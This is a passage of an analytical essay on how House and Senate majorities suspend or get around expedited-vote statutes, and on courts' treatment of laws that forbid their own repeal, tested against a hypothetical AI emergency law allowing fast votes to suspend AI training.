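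On March 11, Republican leaders stopped the committee's fifteen-day count with a clause in the special rule for a bill to fund the government through September. Under the clause, which the National Taxpayers Union's *When Is a Calendar Day Not a Calendar Day* reproduces, each day left in the 2025 session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions on the February emergencies. The committee would therefore never reach its fifteenth day, and Meeks could not make a privileged motion to discharge the committee. The House adopted the rule by 216 votes to 214, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, March 11th, 2025*. One Republican and all 213 Democrats who voted opposed it.

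A Republican could vote against the clause only by voting against the whole rule, which the leaders needed to take up the funding bill.

The leaders repeated the maneuver on April 9, after Trump declared another emergency on April 2 and imposed tariffs on most of the world. They attached the clause, which ran through September 30, to the rule for a budget resolution. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Virginia Foxx, the Republican managing the rule, described the clause in one sentence and spent the rest of her opening speech on the budget. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called it a "procedural gimmick" for hiding from voters. Trump partly suspended the tariffs the same day.

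McGovern had taken the other side when Democrats controlled the House. He spoke for the Colombia rule in 2008 and chaired the Rules Committee in 2021, when Democrats blocked votes on the COVID-19 emergency. Republicans had also changed sides, having condemned Democrats in 2008 for avoiding a vote on Colombia.

The clause did not affect the Senate, where Democrats used the Act to force votes. According to The Washington Times (2025), by September 2025 the Senate had passed a resolution ending the Canada tariffs, with a few Republican votes, but had failed to pass one ending the global tariffs. In late October the Senate passed three more, on tariffs against Canada, Brazil and most other countries. The House never took up the Senate's resolutions.

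### When did the September rule expire?

By September, House leaders needed an extension. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 707* (2025), adopted on September 16, moved the end date of the earlier blocks to March 31, 2026. It also covered an emergency that Trump had declared on July 30 to impose tariffs on Brazil. For Brazil, the drafters dropped the language about calendar days and instead provided that the Act's procedures would not apply.

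Six Republicans at first voted no, enough to defeat the rule. The leaders held the vote open while they negotiated. Three of the six then switched, and the rule passed 213 to 211. One of the three, Tom McClintock of California, explained his switch in *Vote Note* (McClintock 2025). He thought that the resolution went beyond the majority's right to choose which bills reach the floor, because it extended the president's power over tariffs. He voted yes after Speaker Mike Johnson promised to end the block on January 31 and to set up a Republican working group on tariffs. On the floor the next day, McGovern mocked the deal, observing that the House already had a trade subcommittee.

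The block expired at the end of January 2026. The text of the change, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), replaces "March 31, 2026" with "January 31, 2026" in all three tariff sections of the September 16 resolution. Erin Houchin, the Republican who presented it on September 17, gave the same date. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* gives the new date as December 31, 2025.

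The dates support this. About five of the committee's fifteen days had passed when the House stopped counting them in March 2025. Another ten would have passed by February 10, 2026, and Meeks said that day that the resolutions on Canada and Mexico were due for a vote that week. If the block had ended in December, the resolutions would probably have come due in January.

### The rule that failed

On February 10 the leaders tried to stop the clock again, with a new clause in a special rule for three unrelated bills. The clause would have run through July 31, 2026, and covered four emergencies declared in 2025, according to PRIA's *All Roll Calls*, a database of congressional votes.

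Supporters of the rule asked the House to wait for the Supreme Court, which had heard arguments in November about whether the president could impose these tariffs. McClintock, a self-described tariff skeptic, accepted that argument and voted for the rule. Opponents said that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and that tariffs are a tax. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, objected to the method because he thought a special rule should set the terms of debate for a bill and not carry unrelated provisions that give the leaders more power over members. He had accepted the earlier blocks but turned against the practice in September, telling The Washington Times that it had "become a pattern".

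The leaders postponed the vote for several hours and then held it open beyond the usual five minutes. They persuaded some doubtful Republicans, but not Kiley, Thomas Massie of Kentucky or Don Bacon of Nebraska. The rule failed by 214 votes to 217.

Republican defections alone do not explain why the February rule failed when the September one had passed. Three Republicans voted against each.

| Vote on the special rule | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats against | Result |
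|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | 216 | 1 | 213 | Adopted |
| September 16, 2025 | 213 | 3 | 208 | Adopted |
| February 10, 2026 | 214 | 3 | 214 | Rejected |

The number of Democrats voting had risen by six since September, when vacant seats and absences had left them with 208 votes. If 214 had voted then, the rule would have lost by 213 to 217. The leaders needed their promises to McClintock and the other two Republicans who switched to win in September, but those promises were enough only because so few Democrats voted.

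After the defeat, the Rules Committee approved a new rule without the tariff clause, so Republicans who wanted the unrelated bills could still have them. The next day the House passed Meeks's resolution on Canada by 219 votes to 211, according to POPVOX's *H.J.Res. 72*. At least five Republicans must have voted for it, since Democrats had only 214 votes the day before. More Republicans were therefore willing to vote against the tariffs than against their leaders' rule.

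The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. J. Res. 72* (2026) would have ended the emergency behind the Canada tariffs. The Senate received it on February 12 and sent it to the Finance Committee, which also had 15 calendar days to report it. In June, Congress Docket's tracking page, *H.J.Res. 72*, still listed that referral as the last action. Nearly a year after Meeks introduced the resolution, supporters had won a vote in the House but had not changed the tariffs.

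### The votes on the Iran war

In 2026 the House voted repeatedly on whether to end American participation in a war with Iran. Three attempts failed before the House approved a concurrent resolution on June 3, by 215 votes to 208 with the help of four Republicans, according to CBS News' *House votes to rein in Trump on Iran* (2026). ABC News' *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war* (2026) called the measure largely symbolic. The Senate also adopted the resolution in June, but it had little power to make Trump withdraw, and fighting resumed in July after a lull.

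On July 23 the House approved another resolution by 214 to 208, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026). The same four Republicans supported it. In September the House passed another by 220 to 204, with seven Republicans in favor, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* (2026).

Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, said the main aim was to end the war, but the votes also kept members from hiding their positions. Meeks planned to go further by forcing a vote on authorizing a lawsuit to enforce the resolution both chambers had adopted in June.

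The House had already protected part of this procedure. In January 2019, weeks after Republicans had blocked the Yemen votes, the new Democratic majority adopted the standing order that stops members from tabling motions to discharge war powers measures. Each new House had to adopt the order again. Democrats did so in 2021, and Republicans did so in 2023, after taking control of the House, and in 2025.

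The order does not stop the majority from using a special rule. The House disabled war powers procedures in December 2019 and January 2020 while the order was in force. The Speaker can also slow the process by designating a district work period, when members return home, because those days do not count toward the war powers deadlines.

The votes that went ahead on Iran were also on resolutions that could not bind the president. A joint resolution could have become binding law, but the War Powers Resolution gives members no expedited way to force a House vote on one that withdraws forces. The Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected such a joint resolution on July 23. If it had passed, Democrats could not have forced a House vote on it, and Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it. House leaders who oppose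 a measure have less reason to fight a vote on it when it cannot bind the president.

### Why did some votes survive?

The most obvious difference is the size of the majority. In 2008 Democrats adopted the Colombia rule by 29 votes and the Medicare rule by 47. They could lose ten members on the Colombia rule and still win easily. In February 2026, if every member voted and every Democrat opposed the rule, Republicans could lose only one of their own. They lost three, and two of those three would have had to switch for the rule to pass. In September 2025, the rule would have failed on a tie if one more Republican had opposed it.

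A large majority is not necessary, however. Republicans stopped the clock in March 2025 by a margin of two votes. The leaders need a majority of those voting only once, and whether they get it depends on how many members of their own party will vote against them on procedure.

That number can be smaller than the number who support the measure. Of the four Republicans who voted to end the Iran war in June and July, only Massie had opposed the tariff rule in February. The other three might have supported a rule blocking the Iran votes if the leaders had proposed one. The four votes therefore don't establish that the Iran procedure survived because those members were ready to defend it.

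Support for blocking votes may also fall with repeated use. Kiley accepted the early tariff blocks but changed sides when the leaders kept asking for more. By February 2026 the House had been avoiding the same votes for almost eleven months, and each extension required another vote. The Yemen rule needed to last only until the end of that Congress, and the Colombia rule had no end date. An opponent of an AI suspension might need to block a vote for even less time, since the certificate in the example starts a procedure that lasts only ten days.

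The rest of the rule may also have affected whether it passed. The March 2025 clause was in a rule for a bill to keep the government open, so a Republican who helped defeat the rule risked blame for a shutdown. The February 2026 clause was in a rule for three unrelated bills, and the Rules Committee replaced that rule the night it was defeated. But the September 2025 rule also covered ordinary bills, and the leaders still won the vote.

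These cases cannot show how much each factor mattered. The House rejected only one of the rules meant to block a vote, in an election year when the majority was slim, a Supreme Court case was pending, and many Republicans disliked the policy. The record is also selective, because if leaders count their votes and decide not to propose a rule, the vote goes ahead and leaves little evidence that they considered blocking it. This may have happened with the Iran votes, or the leaders may have thought a symbolic resolution was not worth a fight.

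Three Republicans and every Democrat were enough to restore the tariff vote in February 2026. Defeating the Colombia rule in April 2008 would have required fifteen more Democrats to vote no.

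## Is a vote required by law safer in the Senate?

The Senate has no equivalent of the House's special rule, and its written rules let a minority defend an expedited procedure. But a simple majority of senators can reinterpret those rules. Republicans used that power in May 2025 to expedite three resolutions, and in January 2026 to remove expedited status from a resolution on Venezuela.

### What a minority can defend

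The majority leader usually schedules Senate business by unanimous consent, asking all senators to accept a time for a vote and a limit on debate. A single objection blocks the agreement. If the leader asks to postpone a vote that a statute requires, any senator who wants the vote can object.

The leader could instead propose a resolution setting the statutory procedure aside, but senators can filibuster it. Under the Senate's Rule XXII, ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of those voting, or 67 if all 100 senators vote, instead of the usual 60. The change then needs only a majority to pass, but 34 senators can prevent that vote.

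These rules let the minority force a timely, public decision on whether to take up a resolution, but the majority can still refuse to take it up.

### How 51 senators can get around the rules

A senator who thinks the Senate is breaking its rules can raise a point of order. The presiding officer, known as the chair, normally rules on it with advice from the Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the rules. Any senator can appeal, and the Senate decides the appeal by majority vote. That decision becomes a precedent for later rulings, even if it contradicts the text of the rule.

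Suppose the expert body in the AI emergency law issues its certificate, and 52 senators would vote to suspend training if the resolution came to a final vote. The majority leader opposes the suspension. Three of the 52 belong to the leader's party and will vote with the leader on procedural questions.

1. A supporter moves to take up the resolution. The emergency law prevents a filibuster of this motion, so a simple majority could pass it.
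2. The leader raises a point of order, claiming that the certificate is too vague to start the expedited procedure.
3. The Parliamentarian advises that the certificate is valid, and the chair rules against the leader.
4. The leader appeals. The law's limits on debate also apply to appeals, so supporters cannot filibuster. On the question of whether the ruling should stand, 49 senators vote yes and 51 vote no.
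5. The resolution loses its fast track. Its supporters now need 60 votes to end a filibuster, and they have 52.

The leader has stopped a measure that most senators support, using 51 votes instead of the 67 needed to end debate on a formal rule change. If the expert body later issues a similar certificate, the chair can follow the new precedent without another vote.

The chair can also decline to rule and submit the question to the Senate, as Rule XX allows. The majority then wins without having to overturn a ruling. If senators split evenly, the vice president can break the tie.

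### What majorities have changed since 2013

Senators call it the "nuclear option" when a majority uses a precedent to override the accepted meaning of a rule. Democrats used it in November 2013. The chair ruled that Rule XXII required 60 votes to end debate on a nomination, and 52 senators voted to overturn the ruling. Since then a simple majority has been able to end debate on nominees to executive offices and lower courts, although the text of Rule XXII still requires three-fifths of the Senate.

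Republicans extended the precedent to Supreme Court nominees in April 2017, also with 52 votes. In 2019 they cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to two for district judges and most officials below cabinet rank. In September 2025 they let the Senate consider many nominees as a group. The Senate Press Gallery's *Senate schedule* lists a cloture vote on one resolution to do this.

As of December 2026, senators can still filibuster ordinary legislation. President Trump pressed Republicans to abolish the filibuster so that they could pass a voter identification bill, and some senators responded by putting their positions in writing, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026).

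Democrats will have to decide what to do about it when they take control in January. Greene explains that their 56 seats are enough to override the Senate's rules. Because a Republican vice president would break ties, they would need 51 of those 56 votes to change the rules by precedent, and several Democrats have opposed reform. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts five approaches under discussion and notes that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping change ineffective until 2029.

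If a majority abolished the legislative filibuster, removing a resolution's fast track would do less damage, because the 52 supporters in the example could pass the suspension as an ordinary measure. They would still need a way to bring it to the floor against the majority leader's wishes.

### The California waivers

When the EPA sent Congress the three relabeled California waivers in 2025, Republicans held 53 Senate seats. That was enough to pass resolutions canceling the waivers if the Congressional Review Act applied. Otherwise, Republicans would have needed votes from outside their party to end a filibuster.

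The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, had concluded that an earlier California waiver was an order, not a rule. Spencer Fane's *U.S. Senate Disapproves California's Clean Air Act Waivers* reprints GAO's statement that the same analysis would apply to the three new waivers. The Parliamentarian also advised that the resolutions did not qualify for the expedited procedure. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2025) shows that the chair confirmed this on May 21, 2025, when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked about it on the floor.

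Majority Leader John Thune avoided asking for a ruling on the waivers themselves. He first brought up a resolution on a different regulation, about hydrogen vehicles, and used it to set two precedents.

The first dealt with a provision of the Act that waives all points of order once a resolution has left committee. Thune raised a point of order that this provision conflicted with others in the same section. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections* explains that the Act also allows debate on appeals, which suggests that senators can raise points of order and appeal the rulings on them. The chair said the Senate had never considered the matter, and submitted this question to senators: "Shall points of order be in order under the Congressional Review Act?"

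Schumer moved to table the question, which would have killed it, but lost 46 to 52. Democrats then forced votes on five motions to recess and one to adjourn, all of which failed. The Senate then answered yes, 51 to 46.

Thune's second point of order concerned which resolutions qualify for the fast track. The chair again submitted the question to the Senate, and the vote was again 51 to 46. Under this precedent, a resolution qualifies if it meets the Act's requirements or if GAO has decided that the agency's action is a rule. A GAO opinion that the action is not a rule therefore no longer disqualifies a resolution.

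The Senate voted 51 to 46 to take up the first California resolution before adjourning at 1:21 a.m., according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). Later on May 22 it passed all three resolutions, by 51 to 44, 51 to 45 and 49 to 46, as the next day's *Daily Digest* shows. None of these majorities was large enough to end a filibuster.

The parties disagreed about whether Republicans had used the nuclear option. Schumer called the plan "going nuclear" and quoted Thune's remark from a few months earlier that overriding the Parliamentarian was "totally akin to killing the filibuster". Thune, who spoke after him, argued that GAO's intervention was unprecedented because it had given its opinion on something an agency had itself submitted as a rule. He said the Senate should vote to decide new questions that divide senators.

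Thune was right that the Senate had not overturned a ruling, because the chair never ruled on the questions he raised. But the Parliamentarian had already advised that the resolutions did not qualify, and the majority got the same result as if it had overruled her. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, said he could not recall the Senate ever having decided a legislative outcome this way, since previous fights had been over nominations.

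Whitehouse also pointed out that Republicans could have amended the Act. An amendment would have needed House approval, and the Senate minority could have filibustered it. The Act's reservation clause lets the Senate change its part of the procedure alone, but only "in the same manner" as any other rule. Ending debate on a formal change would therefore have taken up to 67 votes.

The precedent makes the fast track available for more measures. Whitehouse warned that an agency could now submit a lease, permit or license to Congress, which could then cancel it by simple majority, and he promised that Democrats would use the precedent too. An expedited procedure can therefore come to cover much more than the Congress that wrote it intended. A future majority could stretch the AI emergency law similarly, for example by treating a certificate about one danger as grounds for a fast vote on another.

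### The Venezuela resolution

Joint resolutions that would withdraw American forces from hostilities also have an expedited procedure in the Senate. The law that provides it is separate from the War Powers Resolution and does not cover the House. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, used the procedure to seek a vote on Venezuela, where American forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro at the start of January 2026.

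On January 8 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to discharge Kaine's resolution from committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The five Republicans who joined the Democrats were Rand Paul, Josh Hawley, Todd Young, Lisa Murkowski and Susan Collins, as reported in NOTUS's *Republicans Kill Venezuela War Powers Resolution Before Final Vote*. Trump then pressured the Republicans who had supported it, according to Reuters' *US Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers* (2026).

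The Congressional Record for January 14 shows how the resolution lost its expedited status. When Kaine moved to take it up, Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, raised a point of order that it was not entitled to privilege "due to U.S. troops not being engaged in hostilities". The chair did not rule and instead asked the Senate, "Is the point of order well taken?" Senators split 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie by voting to sustain the point of order.

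Hawley and Young had changed sides. If either had voted no, the point of order would have failed 49 to 51. Both could support it on the narrower ground that no hostilities were under way, without voting directly against withdrawing American forces.

Kaine disputed that, arguing that strikes on boats, a naval blockade and the seizure of Venezuelan oil were all hostilities. Risch had asked the administration to confirm that the operation had ended and that American personnel were no longer involved in hostilities. In the answer Kaine read out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed neither and said only that there were currently no American armed forces in Venezuela.

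Democrats had used the same objection eighteen months earlier. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to force a vote on ending the use of American forces to run a pier delivering aid to Gaza. Ben Cardin, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, raised a point of order in almost the same words Risch later used. Cruz answered that the pier had come under fire twice and that a Pentagon spokesperson had called the area an active war zone. Cardin said that American troops were not engaged in the fighting. The Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge* (2024) reports that the Senate sustained the point of order, 48 to 46.

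Kaine voted for Cardin's point of order in 2024 and against Risch's in 2026. Risch and Vance, who was a senator in 2024, did the reverse. Thune also voted against Cardin's point of order, but in May 2025 he cited it as a model of how the Senate should settle such questions. Nearly every senator sided with the president of their own party, although a senator could defend voting differently in the two cases because the facts in Gaza and Venezuela differed.

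Republicans repeated the maneuver against a resolution on Cuba on April 28, 2026, by a vote of 51 to 47, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Blocks Democratic Push to Rein In Trump With Cuba War Powers* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida again argued that American troops were not engaged in hostilities, despite an ongoing blockade. Kaine replied that Congress should be able to stop a war before it starts, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Senate kills effort to stop Trump war against Cuba*.

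On Iran, where the fighting was harder to deny, senators did vote on whether to advance a resolution. The resolution failed to advance on July 30, 49 to 50, with three Republicans in favor and one Democrat, John Fetterman, against, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP blocks push to limit Trump's war powers* (2026).

These points of order were easier to defend because the War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", the word that triggers the procedure. A majority can therefore say that it is applying the law rather than setting it aside. The AI emergency law would leave less room for that argument, because its trigger is a certificate that the expert body either has or has not issued. Senators could still claim that the certificate was defective. If the statute barred challenges to a certificate in the Senate, the chair would probably rule against them, and they would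 have to overturn the ruling openly, which would be more embarrassing but would take no more votes.

### Do the Senate's rules bind new senators?

Unlike the House, the Senate does not adopt new rules every two years. Under its Rule V, in language dating from 1959, the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them "as provided in these rules". The Senate's part of the AI emergency law would therefore stay in force after an election without a vote to renew it.

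Defenders of this practice argue that the Senate is a continuing body. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats are up for election every two years. The other two-thirds of the members stay in office, which is more than enough for a quorum, so the Senate never has to organize itself from nothing. The Supreme Court described the Senate this way in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), when it considered whether a Senate committee's investigation could continue after a Congress ended.

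The continuing-body argument explains why the Senate has rules on the first day of a new Congress, but it explains less well why a majority should need 67 votes to end debate on changing them. A company's board with staggered terms is also continuous, but that does not determine how many directors should be needed to amend the bylaws. The Senate also does not treat itself as continuous for every purpose, since unfinished bills die in both chambers at the end of each Congress.

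Critics therefore see the two-thirds requirement as entrenchment. Senators adopted its present form in 1975, and none of them is still in office. Critics argue that if the Constitution lets each chamber determine its rules, a majority of today's senators should be able to do so, and a past majority should not be able to give 34 of them a veto. In 1957, Vice President Richard Nixon similarly advised that a majority could adopt new rules at the start of a Congress despite inherited restrictions. In February 1975 a majority of senators endorsed that position, but the Senate reversed itself within weeks as part of the compromise that set the current thresholds.

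One reply is that senators consent to the old rules by continuing to work under them. This is weak if the rules prevent the majority from withdrawing its consent. A better reply is that the majority can get around the rules by raising a point of order and setting a new precedent with 51 votes. On that view, the two-thirds requirement is closer to a convention, which majorities follow because they expect to be in the minority one day and want the same protection.

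But a convention protects an expedited procedure only while senators value it more than winning the current dispute. Hawley and Young changed sides on Venezuela in less than a week, and the AI emergency law would give the majority ten days to persuade senators to switch.

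## Will courts stop a later Congress from repealing a law that says it cannot be repealed?

Each chamber can drop a voting procedure by itself, but changing the policy in a statute takes a new law. Congress might try to forbid such a law in advance. Suppose the AI emergency law says that no later Congress may abolish the expert body before 2040. In 2030 a new Congress abolishes the body anyway, and a member of the body sues, arguing that the 2030 law is void. The courts would almost certainly uphold the 2030 law.

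Courts would let the repeal stand under the last-in-time rule, by which the later of two conflicting statutes prevails. The Constitution overrides a statute because it ranks higher, but these two statutes have the same rank. The section protecting the expert body is only part of the older statute, so Congress can abolish the body without first repealing that section.

Judges are more cautious about finding a repeal when the later law does not mention the earlier one. They try to give effect to both, and usually find an implied repeal only if the two cannot be reconciled. They are especially reluctant to find one in an appropriations law, whose main purpose is to provide money. A vague law in 2030 might therefore leave the expert body in place.

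### From Blackstone to Rock Creek Park

The last-in-time rule determines which statute a judge applies. The broader rule against entrenchment bars a legislature from limiting the lawmaking power of its successors. American courts usually trace it to the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1765 that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not."

Blackstone's example was a 1495 statute that protected people from treason charges for having served whoever was king at the time. It barred even a later Parliament from condemning them. Blackstone thought the statute worked in ordinary trials but could not restrain Parliament. He reasoned that Parliament has no superior, and that an earlier Parliament would be superior to the present one if it could bind it. Scholars dispute whether this reasoning fits Congress, which gets its powers from a written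 constitution.

The US Supreme Court considered the maxim in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). In 1795 the Georgia legislature had sold about 35 million acres to land companies that had bribed many of its members. Voters replaced the legislature, and in 1796 the new one canceled the sale. By then some of the land had passed to buyers who said they knew nothing of the bribes. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that, for general legislation, "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". But the Court held that Georgia could not take the land back, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

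The most famous American statement of the rule therefore comes from a case in which the later legislature lost. *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, an article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, classes Marshall's sentence as dicta, a remark the decision did not depend on. Marshall refused to let the bribery affect the result because he thought a court should not examine legislators' motives in a lawsuit between two private people.

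In *Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Co. v. Debolt* (1853), a company claimed that its charter protected it from a new state tax. The Court upheld the tax. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that no legislature can strip its successors of their sovereign powers unless the state's constitution allows it. He accepted that Ohio's constitution, as the state had long interpreted it, let the legislature promise tax exemptions, but he ruled against the company because its charter did not promise one clearly enough. The other justices in the majority did not all share his reasoning, so his statement about binding successors carries little weight as precedent.

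The rule mattered more in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). An Ohio law of 1846 "permanently established" a county's seat of government in Canfield once residents gave land and $5,000 for public buildings. They did so, but in 1874 the legislature provided for moving the seat to Youngstown. The Court ruled against Canfield for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Ohio had kept its promise, because "permanently" did not mean forever. The state also could not have made a binding contract on such a subject, since every legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

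*Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) is the closest of these cases to a federal no-repeal clause. In 1890 Congress created Rock Creek Park in Washington, D.C., "perpetually dedicated" the land to public use, and charged nearby landowners part of the cost. Congress later approved a fire station in the park, and some of the neighbors sued to stop it. The Court decided they had no property right in keeping the park unchanged. It also held that, despite the word "perpetually", the will of one Congress "does not impose itself upon those to follow in succeeding years".

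That sentence mattered to the result, because the neighbors relied on the dedication. But the 1890 law had not barred a later Congress from changing the park. None of the cases from *Fletcher* to *Reichelderfer* involved a federal statute that expressly prohibited its own repeal.

### Laws that demand a mention by name

Instead of forbidding repeal, Congress more often takes the weaker step of requiring a later law to state that it overrides the earlier one. Section 201(b) of the National Emergencies Act is a strict example. A later law supersedes that part of the Act only if the new law does so "in specific terms", refers to that part, and declares that it supersedes it.

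Under a clause like this, a later Congress can still repeal the law by a majority vote if it uses the required words. The difficulty comes when Congress passes a law that plainly conflicts with the old one but omits those words.

In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court considered the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set rules for hearings and provided that later laws could change them only "expressly". A later immigration law set up its own deportation hearings without mentioning the 1946 Act. The Court applied the immigration law because its text and the debates in Congress made the purpose clear, and it refused to require Congress to use "magical passwords" to override the earlier Act.

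The Supreme Court went further in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Edward Dorsey sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine in August 2008. Because he had an earlier drug conviction, the law at the time required a sentence of at least ten years. On August 3, 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold for mandatory minimums from 5 grams to 28, so a new offender who sold the same amount would face no minimum. The judge sentenced Dorsey that September.

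Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court gave Dorsey the benefit of the Fair Sentencing Act, although an 1871 statute seemed to rule this out. That statute says that repealing a criminal law does not reduce penalties for earlier crimes unless the repealing law does so "expressly", and the Fair Sentencing Act had no such provision. The justices reasoned that a later Congress remains free to repeal the 1871 statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it, and may do any of these by implication.

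The 1871 statute still had some effect. The majority treated it as a background principle, so before finding an exception, a court must be sure that the ordinary signs of meaning clearly support one. The majority called this level of clarity "plain import" or "fair implication". It found that clarity partly in another sentencing law, which tells judges to use the guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, and partly in the unfairness of imposing penalties that Congress had just rejected.

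Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court dissented because they did not find the new law clear enough, but all nine agreed that the 1871 Congress could not require a later law to include an express statement. The decision depended on this point because Dorsey would have lost if the word "expressly" had bound Congress.

### A dispute over gun records

Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly this reasoning applies. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request, but its Exemption 3 lets them withhold records that another statute keeps secret. In 2009 Congress provided, as part of a long appropriations bill, that future secrecy laws would qualify for the exemption only if they cited it. Senator Patrick Leahy, the provision's sponsor, wanted to stop members from hiding exemptions in long bills.

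Since 2003, an appropriations provision called the Tiahrt Rider had restricted the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from disclosing a database used to trace guns. Two months after creating the citation requirement, Congress reenacted the rider in nearly the same words, without the citation.

Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results in December 2020. A Ninth Circuit panel decided that the rider no longer kept the records secret, while the Second Circuit held in *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms* that it still did. The Second Circuit judges thought the familiar wording was plain, and that Congress could set a principle for interpreting later statutes but could not constrain those statutes.

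Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented in the Ninth Circuit, argued that the citation requirement was unconstitutional because an earlier Congress could not add a step, even one as small as a citation, to the Constitution's process for making law.

The Notice & Comment article argues that Bumatay's theory goes too far. Courts often demand a clear statement before they read a statute to have a drastic effect, and his theory would cast doubt on statutes from the 1870s that set general rules for reading federal law. The article also argues that a citation requirement makes members aware of the law they are changing. That is a reasonable defense of the requirement as a guide to interpretation, but it does not explain why a court should ignore a later law whose meaning is clear.

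The Ninth Circuit (2021) later issued a new opinion that avoided the constitutional question. No party had disputed that the citation requirement applied, so the judges treated any argument about entrenchment as waived. ATF (2024) still relied on the Second Circuit's decision when the city of Baltimore sought similar records.

Courts would probably treat section 201(b) like the 1871 statute. A court could use it to resist reading an ambiguous law as an exception to the National Emergencies Act, but should apply a later law that clearly conflicts with the Act. A similar clause in the AI emergency law could protect the expert body from accidental repeal, but a majority could still abolish the body openly.

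### When the government has signed a contract

*Fletcher* left an exception that is still important. A government may bind itself by contract and keep its power to change the law, but it may owe money if it breaks the contract.

The leading federal case is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators did not have enough money to pay off the depositors of every failing savings bank, so they encouraged healthier institutions and investors to take the banks over. One buyer, Glendale Federal, absorbed a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by about $734 million. In return, regulators let buyers count such shortfalls toward their capital requirements as an asset called "goodwill," which they could write off over decades.

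In 1989 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted the use of goodwill as capital. Three institutions fell out of compliance, and regulators seized two of them. All three sued for breach of contract. The Supreme Court held the government liable for damages by seven votes to two, but the law stayed in force.

Justice David Souter's main opinion discussed Blackstone and *Fletcher* at length, but the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could forbid repeal, because nobody asked it to block the 1989 law. Souter wrote for only four justices, and one of them did not join every part. The opinion examined the government's defenses through roughly these questions:

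1. Did the government make a contract? Courts presume that a statute sets policy and does not promise anyone that the policy will last. The official who signs must also have authority to make the promise. In *Winstar*, regulators had negotiated individual agreements and had authority to do so.
2. What did it promise? Souter read the agreements as promises to cover the buyers' losses if the rules changed. They did not oblige Congress to leave the rules alone.
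3. Would enforcing the promise block a sovereign power? If it would, for example by exempting a company from a tax, the government must have surrendered the power in unmistakable terms. Souter thought that ordinary damages did not block Congress from regulating banks, so the buyers did not have to meet that standard.
4. Does the new law excuse the government? A public and general law that happens to prevent performance can excuse it, as it would excuse a private party. A law aimed largely at escaping the government's own contracts does not. Even with a general law, the government must show that the contract did not leave it with the risk of the change.

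Three other justices, led by Antonin Scalia, reached the same result more directly. They thought the promise was unmistakable, because the agreements made no sense unless the government was promising particular regulatory treatment.

States face a stricter limit than Congress because the Contract Clause applies only to them. Under the two-step test the Supreme Court described in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a court first asks whether the state law substantially impairs a contract, considering how far it undermines the bargain, upsets reasonable expectations and prevents people from protecting their rights. If it does, the court asks whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose.

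Courts are more suspicious when a state changes its own obligations. In 1962, New York and New Jersey promised bondholders that they would limit the use of certain Port Authority revenue for passenger railroads. Both states repealed the promise in 1974 to help pay for public transport. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal by four votes to three, finding it neither reasonable nor necessary. The Court also said that a state can bind itself financially but cannot contract away some essential powers, including its power to take property for public use.

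A contract mainly makes it more expensive for Congress to change policy. If members of the AI expert body had employment contracts, the government might owe them money after Congress abolished the body, but a court would not restore it.

### The Medicare board that Congress was not supposed to repeal

In the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, Congress tried to protect a policy from later majorities. The law created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, with 15 appointed members, to restrain Medicare spending. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary would put the savings into effect on August 15 unless Congress intervened. If the board failed to make a required proposal, the secretary had to write one.

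The text in the U.S. Code (2011) contained two obstacles to changing this arrangement. The first made it out of order for either chamber to consider a bill that would "repeal or otherwise change this subsection", which dealt with how Congress considered the board's proposals. The Senate could waive the ban with the votes of three-fifths of its members, usually 60.

The second was a special procedure for ending the board. Members had to introduce a joint resolution with prescribed wording by February 1, 2017, and Congress had to enact it by August 15 of that year. The resolution needed votes from three-fifths of each chamber's members, and it would have dissolved the board in August 2018.

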